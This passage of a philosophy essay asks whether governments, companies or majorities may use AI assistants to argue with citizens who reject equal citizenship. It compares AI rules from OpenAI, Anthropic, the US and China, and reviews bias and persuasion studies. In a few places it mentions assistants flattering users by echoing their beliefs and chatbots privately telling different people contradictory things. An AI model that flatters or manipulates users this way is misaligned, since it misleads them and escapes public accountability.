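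The 2025 Spec comes closest to democratic persuasion when a user seems vulnerable to radicalisation. The model should then discourage involvement and, where relevant, describe the ideology as harmful and widely discredited, without lecturing. Brettschneider would want a state to argue both with someone thinking of joining a violent racist group and with someone who calmly believes women are unfit to vote. Under the Spec, the model should actively discourage the first person but give the second a clear answer and little more.

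OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced five underlying values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

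Objectivity remains a strong default. 林 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* that users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but that a model should not infer one from what it thinks a user prefers. A model should therefore not give a more sympathetic answer just because a user seems to dislike the idea of women voting.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them "philosophically and practically similar", with the absolute prohibitions unchanged, so the 2025 examples are still a reasonable guide to OpenAI's approach. According to a new passage that Mowshowitz quotes, a model undermines human agency if it privately decides what a person "really" wants or what a future society should choose. A model may point out consequences that the user has overlooked, but it should not treat its guess about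 the user's considered opinion as the user's own decision.

OpenAI had given a reason for this restraint in March 2026 in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. If models chose which instructions to obey based on the company's idea of what is good for society, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The company still makes some moral judgments, since it had to decide that slavery is a settled question and euthanasia an open one.

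The rules are weaker in practice than on paper for two reasons. First, under the 2025 version, a business building on OpenAI's models could have its chatbot oppose affirmative action, and users might not know. OpenAI ruled out such hidden slants by third parties where users expect objectivity, particularly in its own ChatGPT. Second, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec.

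### Anthropic: professional reticence

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on rules of action, but the two companies want their models to behave similarly on politics. Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair. By default, Claude should give balanced information, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and keep its political opinions to itself unless asked, as most professionals do with the public. If asked, it may politely decline to share a view while acknowledging that it has one.

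This reticence applies mainly where informed, reasonable people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is unclear. Anthropic's example is abortion. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so even if the answer is unwelcome. The constitution also gives Claude a strong default of respecting basic values that most people share, and lists equality among the things Claude should weigh. It has no sentence like OpenAI's about slavery, so Claude has to judge whether reasonable people still disagree about women's suffrage, and it could hardly conclude that they do. Anthropic also wants Claude to be "diplomatically honest" rather than "dishonestly diplomatic", which counts against a vague reply about differing perspectives.

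Anthropic gives Claude more room to argue than OpenAI's 2025 wording gives its models. Claude may influence beliefs by sharing evidence and giving reasons, and may appeal to emotion or self-interest only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. It may not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's reasoning. Fox wanted to place a similar limit on the state. A useful check in the constitution is whether Claude would be comfortable telling the person how it was trying to influence them.

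But Claude should also be wary of promoting its own views, because it talks to so many people that a small push in each conversation could make opinion across society more uniform. So it could answer the test remark by disagreeing and explaining why women have the same claim to a vote as men. If the user wanted to drop the subject, Claude would have a reason to stop, because under the constitution it should respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. Careful readers of the constitution could disagree about how far Claude should press the argument before that.

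### The American order on "woke AI"

President Trump's July 2025 executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

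The order binds agencies directly, and developers only through their contracts with them. It states a reluctance to regulate models in the private market, so it does not govern what an ordinary customer's chatbot may argue. But a company that sells the same model to everyone may find it easier to change it for all customers than to make a separate version for agencies.

In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, issued guidance requiring agencies to write the two principles into contracts for language models. Agencies must also obtain basic documentation, including the vendor's acceptable use policy and information about the model, and give users a way to report answers that break the principles. The guidance relies more on disclosure and complaints than on a list of permitted opinions.

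The order lets developers intentionally build ideological judgments into a model only if the user's prompt calls for them or the user can readily find out about them. A vendor can meet the second condition by publishing its system prompt or specifications. Justice Souter wanted the same remedy, disclosure, for government advertising.

Suppose an employee at a federal agency types the test remark into the agency's chatbot. The chatbot must be accurate about the Nineteenth Amendment, which has barred states from denying women the vote since 1920. The order doesn't settle whether the chatbot may add that women *should* have the vote. Almost any official would call that a founding commitment rather than a partisan judgment, but the order doesn't define the difference. If the employee asked directly for the chatbot's opinion, the exception for prompted judgments would seem to cover the answer.

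The order's description of DEI includes critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism, along with discrimination by race or sex. It therefore accepts equal treatment of individuals but counts several theories about why groups remain unequal as dogma. In Billingham's terms, the order leaves a thin ideal of equality alone and treats parts of a thick one as ideology. It bans partisan judgments from the right as well as the left, but every dogma it names comes from the left.

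It is easier to agree with the order's complaint about a model that would not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. OpenAI used almost the same question as an example in its 2025 Spec and gave a one-word "Yes" as the right answer.

### China's core socialist values

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023. They apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, but not to research that never reaches the public. Providers and users must "uphold core socialist values". The Communist Party lists twelve of these, including democracy, freedom, equality and patriotism.

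The same article forbids content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, damages the country's image, or promotes ethnic hatred. It also requires providers to take steps against discrimination, including sex discrimination. The Measures encourage positive and uplifting content but do not require chatbots to argue users out of forbidden views.

A 2024 technical standard required providers to keep a compliance test bank that included at least 500 questions a model should refuse. The model had to refuse at least 95% of those it was tested on. The bank also needed at least 500 questions the model should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history and gender, and the model could refuse no more than 5% of those it was tested on. A provider therefore could not comply by having its model avoid politics altogether. A national standard on the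 same subject took effect in November 2025.

A Chinese chatbot could not safely endorse the test remark, because China's constitution gives adult citizens the right to vote regardless of sex and the 2024 standard listed sex discrimination among the risks to prevent. The chatbot could either refuse to discuss the remark or correct it, since the Measures don't specify which.

The result is very different if the user says that China should let opposition parties compete for power. Brettschneider would consider this an ordinary use of equal citizenship, which a liberal state would have no reason to oppose. In China, a provider has to consider whether its model's agreement would incite people to overthrow the socialist system, because the Party's leadership is one of the founding values.

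| Rule | Who must follow it | Treated as settled | Treated as contested | Response to "women should not vote" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | OpenAI's models | Established facts and fundamental human rights | Euthanasia, taxes, affirmative action | Disagree plainly, and argue at length only on request |
| Anthropic's constitution | General-access Claude models | Clear evidence and widely shared basic values | Abortion and similar disputes over values | Disagree and give honest reasons, without pressing |
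| US executive order | Federal agencies, and vendors through contracts | Factual and historical accuracy | Partisan and ideological judgments, especially DEI | State the law and history accurately; the moral answer is left open |
| China's Interim Measures | Providers of public services in mainland China | Core socialist values and the socialist system | Matters that do not threaten these | Do not endorse; refuse or correct |

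All four rules commit AI models to some values and restrain them on other opinions. Only the Chinese rule includes the existing political system among those values. Whether any of these rules is legitimate is a separate question.

### Can a language model be neutral?

Developers and the American government assume that a model can be neutral, or nearly so, on contested questions. Researchers have tested this assumption in several ways, and their results depend heavily on what they count as neutral.

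Early studies often gave models political questionnaires. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Paul Röttger, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues examined the best known, the Political Compass Test, which asks people whether they agree with 62 statements. Researchers had usually forced models to choose one of the printed answers. The models' positions changed when they could reply freely, and sometimes when a question was slightly reworded. A model's score on such a test is therefore poor evidence of what it will tell a user who makes a remark about women voting.

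Developers now test longer answers for political bias. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI says ChatGPT should have no political bias "in any direction". It tested its models with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from liberal, conservative and neutral positions. A grading model checked the answers for five faults, such as expressing personal opinions, covering only one side, or dismissing the user's view. OpenAI found that its models stayed close to objective on neutral prompts and did worse on emotionally charged ones, especially those with a strongly liberal slant.

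Anthropic's test, published in November 2025, used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. One request in a pair might ask for an essay in favour of a policy and the other for an essay against it. A Claude model then judged whether the two answers were equally thorough and helpful. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed in 95% of pairs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97%, OpenAI's GPT-5 in 89% and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%. All four models are now old. Anthropic had an obvious conflict of interest in using its own model as the grader, but it got similar results with GPT-5 as the grader and published the test so that others could repeat it.

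People who read the answers may disagree with the graders. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) asked 10,007 Americans to judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-wing slant in most models. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, the answers became more ambivalent and readers saw less slant. Developers can therefore adjust how neutral a model seems, but the adjusted answers are not necessarily more accurate, because readers can also perceive slant in a true statement that suits one party.

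Jillian Fisher, Ruth Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible — But Here Is How to Approximate It* that complete neutrality is impossible because people disagree about what is neutral, and because choices about training data and design favour some views over others. They take the idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree from Joseph Raz, whose theory of authority Fox used against Brettschneider. A model can approximate neutrality by declining to answer, presenting several reasonable views, or being open about its bias. Each method has drawbacks. For example, a model that declines to say whether women should vote leaves the user's view unchallenged, and one that presents several reasonable views needs a standard for which views are reasonable.

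The paired test has the same difficulty. If it included a request for an essay supporting women's suffrage and another for an essay opposing it, a model that argued both sides equally forcefully would score better than one that hedged when arguing against suffrage. Few people would call the model that hedged politically biased, so the test's designer has to leave that pair out. The score can then show how evenly a model treats the remaining disputes, but only after the designer has decided which disputes to include.

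## Does an AI system that serves a majority inherit the state's permission?

Someone has to decide which questions an AI model treats as settled, and one obvious proposal is to let the majority decide. A developer could collect ratings from a large sample of the public, train an assistant to share the majority's views, and let it argue with everyone else. Brettschneider allows a state to argue with the Klan on behalf of all its citizens, and an assistant that argues on behalf of most of them can seem like a small step from there.

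But wide support does not by itself give anyone the powers of an office. A police officer may stop a speeding car, but a crowd of pedestrians may not, even if they all want it stopped. Whether an AI assistant shares the state's permission depends on which facts about the state give it that permission. Brettschneider's main works on the subject appeared in 2010 and 2012, before modern chatbots, so any application of them to AI is an inference.

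### Six conditions

Brettschneider never lists the conditions of the state's permission. He states some of them in other words, and the rest follow from his argument:

1. The state makes coercive law. For Brettschneider, this is why it owes people its reasons. Rawls ties public reason to the same fact. As *Artificial Persons* (2026), an essay on whether Rawls's theory could count AI systems as persons, explains, he meant public reason for people who are equals and who together hold the final power to coerce one another through law.
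2. The state defends founding values, whatever the majority thinks of them. In *Averting Two Dystopias*, Brettschneider denies that officials should "merely echo" widely held beliefs. People have a right to vote because they are free and equal, so the state should defend that status even when most voters have turned against it.
3. The state speaks in public, and people know that it is speaking. This is an inference. The state argues in order to publicise its reasons, and it can't do that while hiding that they are its own.
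4. Voters and courts can hold the state to account. Brettschneider doesn't make this a condition, so it is also an inference. His two limits would protect nobody if no one could remove or overrule officials who ignored them, and American courts treat elections as the main remedy for official messages that people dislike.
5. Citizens can ignore the state and hear other speakers. Brettschneider denies that anyone has a right not to be persuaded, but he insists that people must be free to reject the state's message and that other voices must remain audible.
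6. The state offers reasons. Brettschneider requires officials to combine rhetoric with truthful reasons, and Fox wants a stricter rule because he thinks other methods threaten people's autonomy.

The state should argue with its citizens because it owes them reasons for its coercive laws. The remaining conditions govern what it may say and how. A speaker that makes no laws does not have the state's duty, but it might still have another kind of permission to argue, as private citizens do.

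### Three arrangements

AI could argue with dissenters under several arrangements, and the differences between them matter more than the technology they share:

- The ministry chatbot: a government runs a chatbot on its own website, labels it as official and publishes its instructions.
- The instructed assistant: a company's general-purpose assistant, which people use for recipes and tax forms, argues for equal citizenship because the government has told the company to make it do so.
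- The majority assistant: a company trains its assistant to prefer whatever most members of the public prefer. The government has no part in this.

| Condition | Basis | Ministry chatbot | Instructed assistant | Majority assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker makes coercive law | Brettschneider | Yes, since it speaks for the government | The government does, but the company does not | No |
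| It defends founding values | Brettschneider | Yes, if it keeps to the substance-based limit | Yes, if the instructions keep to that limit | Only while most people support those values |
| Its speech is public and known to be its own | Inference | People know the source, but few see what it tells others | No, unless the company discloses the instructions | People know the company, but perhaps not how it chose the views |
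| Voters and courts can hold it to account | Inference | Yes, if they can find out what it has told people | Poorly, because government and company can blame each other | Voters cannot; customers can leave |
| Citizens can ignore it and hear others | Brettschneider | Yes | Less easily, if they need the assistant for other things | It depends on whether rival assistants differ |
| It offers reasons | Brettschneider | It can | It can | It can, but a view's popularity is not a reason for it |

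The ministry chatbot comes closest to inheriting the state's permission. It is a new way for the state to use a permission it already has, much like a pamphlet that can reply to its readers. It is also no better than the government that runs it. If a party hostile to Muslims wins an election, that party gains control of the chatbot along with the schools.

The first problem with the instructed assistant is that users aren't told the government is behind what it says. Someone who asks for help with a tax form and receives an argument about equality will take it for the company's opinion or the neutral output of a machine, so they can't discount it as the government's view or punish the government for it at the next election. If officials got their way by threatening the company, they would also be coercing it, as the National Rifle Association accused Maria Vullo of coercing insurers. A label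 such as "The education ministry wrote the instructions for this answer" would fix much of this. The assistant would then be like a newspaper that prints an official advertisement, and close to a ministry chatbot hosted on a company's platform.

The majority assistant does not inherit the state's permission, for deeper reasons that a label would not fix. It has no laws to explain, and it defends equal citizenship only because the majority happens to support it. Suppose 80% of the public believes in equal rights today, and the assistant argues for them. If support falls to 40% after a terrorist attack, the next round of training will reverse the assistant's position when defending equal citizenship matters most.

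Elections also let majorities decide, but they give the winners an office with limited powers, for a limited term, after a campaign in which the losers could speak. Dworkin thought even this was legitimate only if everyone had a fair chance to influence the result. People who rate a chatbot's answers have held no such debate, and they may not know that their preferences will shape how it argues against their neighbours' views.

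Such an assistant is also unlikely to argue with anyone. Companies often train models on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. *AI and Democratic Citizenship* (Giovanola, 2026) reports research suggesting that such training leads models to confirm what users already believe. An assistant might therefore agree with each dissenter in private, even though most of the public would want it to argue.

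### Does a private assistant need public justification?

Most philosophers who write about AI and legitimacy start from an assistant's effect on people, not from persuasion. In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, Iason Gabriel (2022) argued that some AI systems are part of society's basic structure, meaning its main institutions. He argued that those systems must therefore meet a standard of public justification, support citizens' rights and produce fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst off.

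In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoff Keeling apply a similar idea to AI alignment, the problem of which goals or values should govern an AI system. Two popular answers are that a system should follow human intentions, or that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. Gabriel and Keeling consider both incomplete, because neither tells a system what to do when it affects several people with different interests. They also object that neither takes seriously the need to justify a system's behaviour to the people it affects, who hold different beliefs about value. They propose choosing principles through a fair process instead.

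This is a better standard than majority preference, because a fair process has to consider the claims of people who are outvoted. Peter and his opponents, in the example below, would both be entitled to a hearing before anyone decided how an assistant should answer them. But the standard doesn't settle whether the assistant should argue with people. Those who disagree about religion and politics might fairly agree on an assistant that defends equal rights, or on one that answers questions without trying to change their opinions.

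A need for public justification does not give an assistant the state's permission either. If Gabriel is right, a company that runs an important assistant owes people reasons for the assistant's own conduct, such as why it refuses to write one essay but writes another. The company should publish its rules and defend them. It does not follow that the company should also persuade people to accept the country's laws, which it did not make.

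Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, are more favourable to majority choice. Nobody knows for certain which moral principles are correct, or even how to find out, so experts can't simply announce the right values for AI. A democratic choice by the people affected can offer a political justification where a theoretical one is missing. But they warn that such a choice could lead to illegitimate coercion through AI, since some people would live under values they reject. They suggest combining expert judgement with public participation and adding safeguards against an AI monopoly. Monopoly is relevant to the fifth condition because people can hardly hear other speakers if every assistant has the same training.

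Technical alignment methods do not provide legitimacy either. MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* summarises a 2025 article in which Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examined three ways to align a model: collecting moral judgements from a crowd, training on human feedback, and giving the model a written constitution. They found that where people reasonably disagree about morality, none of these methods gives good enough grounds for thinking a controversial answer correct or makes it politically legitimate. The majority assistant relies on crowd judgements and human feedback, so their finding applies to it.

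*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) uses "legitimacy" in the sociological sense, meaning that people recognise an authority's right to its role. On that definition, even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy, because private companies exercise a kind of public authority that nobody clearly gave them. This is a claim about what people will accept, whereas Brettschneider's is about what the state owes them. A majority assistant could pass the first test because most people like that it agrees with them, and still fail the second.

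### Peter, Ruth and Daniel

Suppose three people in the same country each disagree with most of their fellow citizens. Peter thinks women should not vote. Ruth opposes affirmative action, which is popular and which the country's universities practise. Daniel is campaigning against a new law that bars Muslims from teaching in public schools, and about 60% of voters support it. No source compares these cases, so the verdicts on the AI systems are inferences from Brettschneider's and Billingham's principles.

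Peter is the easy case. Billingham wants to confine democratic persuasion to people who reject the thin ideal of equal citizenship, such as those who believe some citizens should be denied the vote. The ministry chatbot may therefore tell Peter that he is wrong and try to change his mind. An instructed assistant may do the same if it discloses whose argument it is making. The majority assistant will probably also conclude that Peter is wrong, because most people support votes for women, but it can't claim to explain the basis of his rights on behalf of the state that guarantees them.

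Ruth is different because she accepts that everyone is an equal citizen but disagrees about what follows from that. Brettschneider would not let the state use democratic persuasion on her. He lets officials take sides on such questions when they speak for themselves, so a minister may defend affirmative action over dinner. An official chatbot always speaks for the ministry, so this exception does not cover it. It should explain the policy and the universities' reasons for it to Ruth, and be equally willing to explain the case against it.

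Some theories are more permissive. Greene would let a government campaign for either side, and Miklosi would let it argue mildly for disputed values, as long as opponents had a platform. Neither view does much to justify the majority assistant, because Greene relies on citizens hearing several governments that disagree, and Miklosi relies on the critics' reply. An assistant that takes its opinions from the majority has neither safeguard built in, and it would pressure Ruth only because she is outnumbered.

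Daniel is outnumbered too, but he is defending equal citizenship against a law that violates it. Excluding people from a public job because of their religion denies them the equal protection of the laws, which even Billingham's thin ideal includes. *Averting Two Dystopias* applies democratic persuasion to policies as well as beliefs, and counts "ordinary citizens protesting unjust state action" among the people who can speak for free and equal citizenship. It follows that the 60% who support the law are the people who need persuading.

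The ministry chatbot serves the government that made the law. It may tell Daniel what the law says and how to challenge it in court. But if it tries to talk him out of his campaign, it is not engaged in democratic persuasion, however calm and well argued its replies, because state speech counts as democratic persuasion only when it promotes equal citizenship. Brettschneider holds that no single institution has sole authority to interpret the founding values, so a court could strike down the law and explain why, and a chatbot could present the court's reasons.

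The majority assistant is wrong to argue with Daniel and leave the law's supporters unchallenged. An assistant trained on the preferences of most white voters in Alabama in 1955 would likewise have argued with Martin Luther King Jr. Better polling would not help, because a larger sample would only measure the majority's preferences more precisely.

Building an assistant that always sides with minorities would be equally mistaken, since Peter belongs to one. Peter and Daniel are both outnumbered, but they differ in whether their views are compatible with everyone's equal standing. To tell them apart, an assistant needs some independent grasp of the ideal of equal standing, which again raises the problem of who defines it. Supporters of the law will say that it protects children and has nothing to do with equality, just as segregationists said that separate schools were equal. A thin ideal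 reduces the number of such disputes but doesn't eliminate them, and a company has no better claim than a ministry to settle the rest.

### Could an assistant argue as a citizen does?

An assistant that fails the state's test does not have to be silent. Private citizens don't make laws or answer to voters, yet Brettschneider thinks they have a duty to argue against bigotry. Billingham, who would severely restrict the state, wants people to defend liberal values in robust debate in civil society. Newspapers publish editorials, and companies can publish their opinions too. So perhaps an assistant may argue with Peter on the same terms as his friends.

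There are good arguments for this, and one concerns facts. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) calls an AI that never persuades anyone about politics "pathological", because it would have to hide the facts most likely to change a user's mind. Peter may believe that women seldom voted in the first elections open to them, or that no country has benefited from their votes. Correcting him would influence his politics, but it would be strange to forbid an assistant to do so.

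Another argument is that people also draw conclusions from silence. If Peter asks directly whether women are fit to vote and the assistant replies that opinions differ, he may conclude that the question is open. Billingham's reply to the complicity argument weakens this point when Peter hasn't asked. A state does not endorse every view it protects, and an assistant that helps Peter plan a birthday party does not endorse his views by leaving them alone. Evading a direct question is harder to defend, because someone who asks an apparently knowledgeable source will infer something even from a refusal to answer.

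The best argument for extending the state's permission to an AI is that it can answer each objection patiently. According to Chambers, Plato's main complaint about orators was that they need not answer anyone. That complaint also applies to monuments, holidays and presidential speeches, but much less to a chatbot. Peter can interrupt it, ask for its evidence, complain that it has misunderstood him and return the next day with a better argument. His relatives may have refused long ago to discuss the subject. For someone in his position, a patient reply may show more respect than a poster on a bus.

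*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* notes that the benefits of AI persuasion depend on what it displaces. A conversation with an assistant is probably an improvement if Peter would otherwise spend the evening on a forum for men who despise women, but probably not if he would otherwise talk to his daughter, who stands to lose her vote.

Still, a citizen's permission depends on facts about citizens, some of which aren't true of an assistant. When Francesca argues with Marco about Muslims, she is one of many people he hears from. She risks the friendship, and Badano and Nuti expect her to change her own mind where he is right. An assistant can concede a point in one conversation, but it will usually start the next with its old position. A popular assistant is also one speaker in millions of conversations at once. According to the persuasion study just mentioned, such systems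 could give great leverage to whoever builds and controls them. No citizen has ever had that kind of influence over private conversation, so a rule that does no harm when Francesca follows it may do harm when a company does.

The comparison with a citizen works better when the user directs the assistant. If Francesca asks an assistant for the best arguments against a ban on mosques and then uses them with Marco, she is still the speaker and he can answer her. If Peter asks the assistant to test his opinions, he has invited the argument and can end it. An assistant that raises the subject uninvited, because its developer wants fewer people to hold Peter's views, has a much weaker claim to be exercising a citizen's freedom.

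### Private, tireless and hard to overhear

One-to-one argument also casts doubt on whether the ministry chatbot meets the conditions it seemed to meet. A mayor's speech reaches everyone in the same words, so reporters can quote any lie or insult in it and opponents can answer. A chatbot writes a new message for each person, and usually nobody else reads it. It could tell Peter that votes for women will strengthen traditional families and tell his sister that they will free women from them. Publishing the chatbot's instructions would reveal its purpose but not what it told either of them.

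Accountability suffers for the same reason. Voters can't punish a minister for messages they have never seen. A person whom the chatbot demeaned might keep a transcript, but showing a pattern would take many transcripts, and the ministry would have most of them. In the cases about Merkel and Dreyer, the courts could examine public statements, one made at a press conference and the other posted on Instagram.

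Brettschneider's requirement that other voices remain audible was designed for speeches and broadcasts. If Ruth's favourite newspaper is full of articles against affirmative action, the requirement is met in the sense that critics can publish and she can read them. But no critic is present to point out what the chatbot omits while it talks to her. Unlike a televised debate, which gives the other side a turn, the chatbot presents the other side only if its developer tells it to or Ruth thinks to ask.

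Giovanola argues that citizens with more political knowledge and better organisations behind them can protect themselves against personalised persuasion, while others remain exposed. A state that gave every home an AI system that could argue without limit would then put the most pressure on the people least able to answer it. This should trouble anyone who defends persuasion in the name of equality. Giovanola also notes that people used to leaving judgements to automated systems tend to defer to them even when they have reason to doubt them.

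Teachers and canvassers have limited time and energy, so a government has always had to choose whom to argue with, and nobody had to write that limit down. A chatbot removes the limit because it can answer Peter's fortieth objection as fluently as his first. Its advantage over human experts also seems to come largely from the volume of information it supplies. Each reply may contain a reason, so the chatbot meets the sixth condition as Brettschneider wrote it, but Peter may stop objecting because he is exhausted.

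These dangers may be smaller in practice than in theory, as the field experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) suggests. The result is reassuring about elections, but it doesn't make secret persuasion permissible, because a ministry that hides its part in an argument fails to publicise its reasons whether or not anyone changes their mind.

### When does agreement count as consent?

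If an AI changes someone's mind, the government or company behind it may say that the person now consents. Brettschneider sets a demanding standard for this in his 2010 article, where he writes that people "must have the option of rejecting egalitarian values" if they are to be truly free to affirm them. A pupil who recites a pledge because the teacher is watching, for example, has not affirmed its values.

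The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar distinction. Rational persuasion uses honest arguments, so that people "authentically endorse" their new beliefs, while manipulation works without their full awareness or understanding. The report adds that researchers disagree about how to tell the two apart in practice. Asking people whose views changed is little help, since those who were successfully manipulated will usually say that the new belief is their own.

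Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, propose judging the process by comparing it with one that most people accept, the deliberative poll. Organisers ask a random sample of citizens for their opinions, give them balanced information, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts who disagree, and then ask for their opinions again. People on opposite sides can accept such a poll without agreeing on which way opinions should move.

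The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls, on subjects such as taxes, voting rules, energy and chatbots. They recruited 4,088 Americans and had about three-quarters of them discuss one group of proposals with one of six AI models for an average of ten minutes. The rest chatted about travel. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Across the proposals, their average opinion tended to move in the same direction as it had in the polls, a pattern that did not appear among those who chatted about travel.

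This is some evidence that ordinary conversation with an AI can inform people without misleading them. But the polls had brought participants' views closer together, while the AI conversations left them slightly more spread out than before, though not clearly more so than in the group that discussed travel. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank in the polls and stayed about the same after the AI conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest the models may have told people what they wanted to hear. They also caution that opinions can move in the same direction for different reasons, and warn developers against training models to match the polls.

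The result is even weaker evidence about an AI that is trying to win an argument, because these models were acting as discussion partners and nobody had told them which conclusion to reach. Measures of average opinion also can't capture one difference between talking to an AI and talking to other citizens. In a deliberative poll, a man who wants to cut a benefit may have to say so to a woman who depends on it. An AI can describe her situation accurately, but it can't be affected by his decision.

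Suppose Peter argues with the ministry chatbot every evening for a month and finally accepts that women should vote. Whether this view is his own depends on how he came to it. It probably is if he knew the ministry was speaking, could have stopped at any time, had heard the best counterarguments from other sources, and can now explain his reasons to a friend without consulting the chatbot. If he gave in at two in the morning because he had run out of answers, his agreement resembles signing a contract to get a salesman to leave. These tests are inferences from Brettschneider's freedom to reject and Fox's account of holding values for reasons. People often fail them after arguing with other people too.

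Even when the new view is Peter's own, a government can't necessarily count it as support for its authority. This hardly matters for votes for women, because women's right to vote never depended on Peter's approval, but it matters a great deal in Ruth's case. If a ministry's chatbot converted most opponents of affirmative action, and ministers then cited public agreement as proof that the policy was acceptable to all, they would be relying on agreement they had produced themselves. Miklosi worries about this kind of cheating, and AI makes it more serious because one side can argue with every opponent individually. The agreement would count for more if Ruth's side had an equally good chatbot and people had talked to both.

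No amount of agreement would justify the law that Daniel opposes. Even if an assistant persuaded him to give up his campaign, and persuaded the dismissed Muslim teachers that their exclusion was fair, the law would still deny the teachers the equal standing that makes their consent worth asking for.
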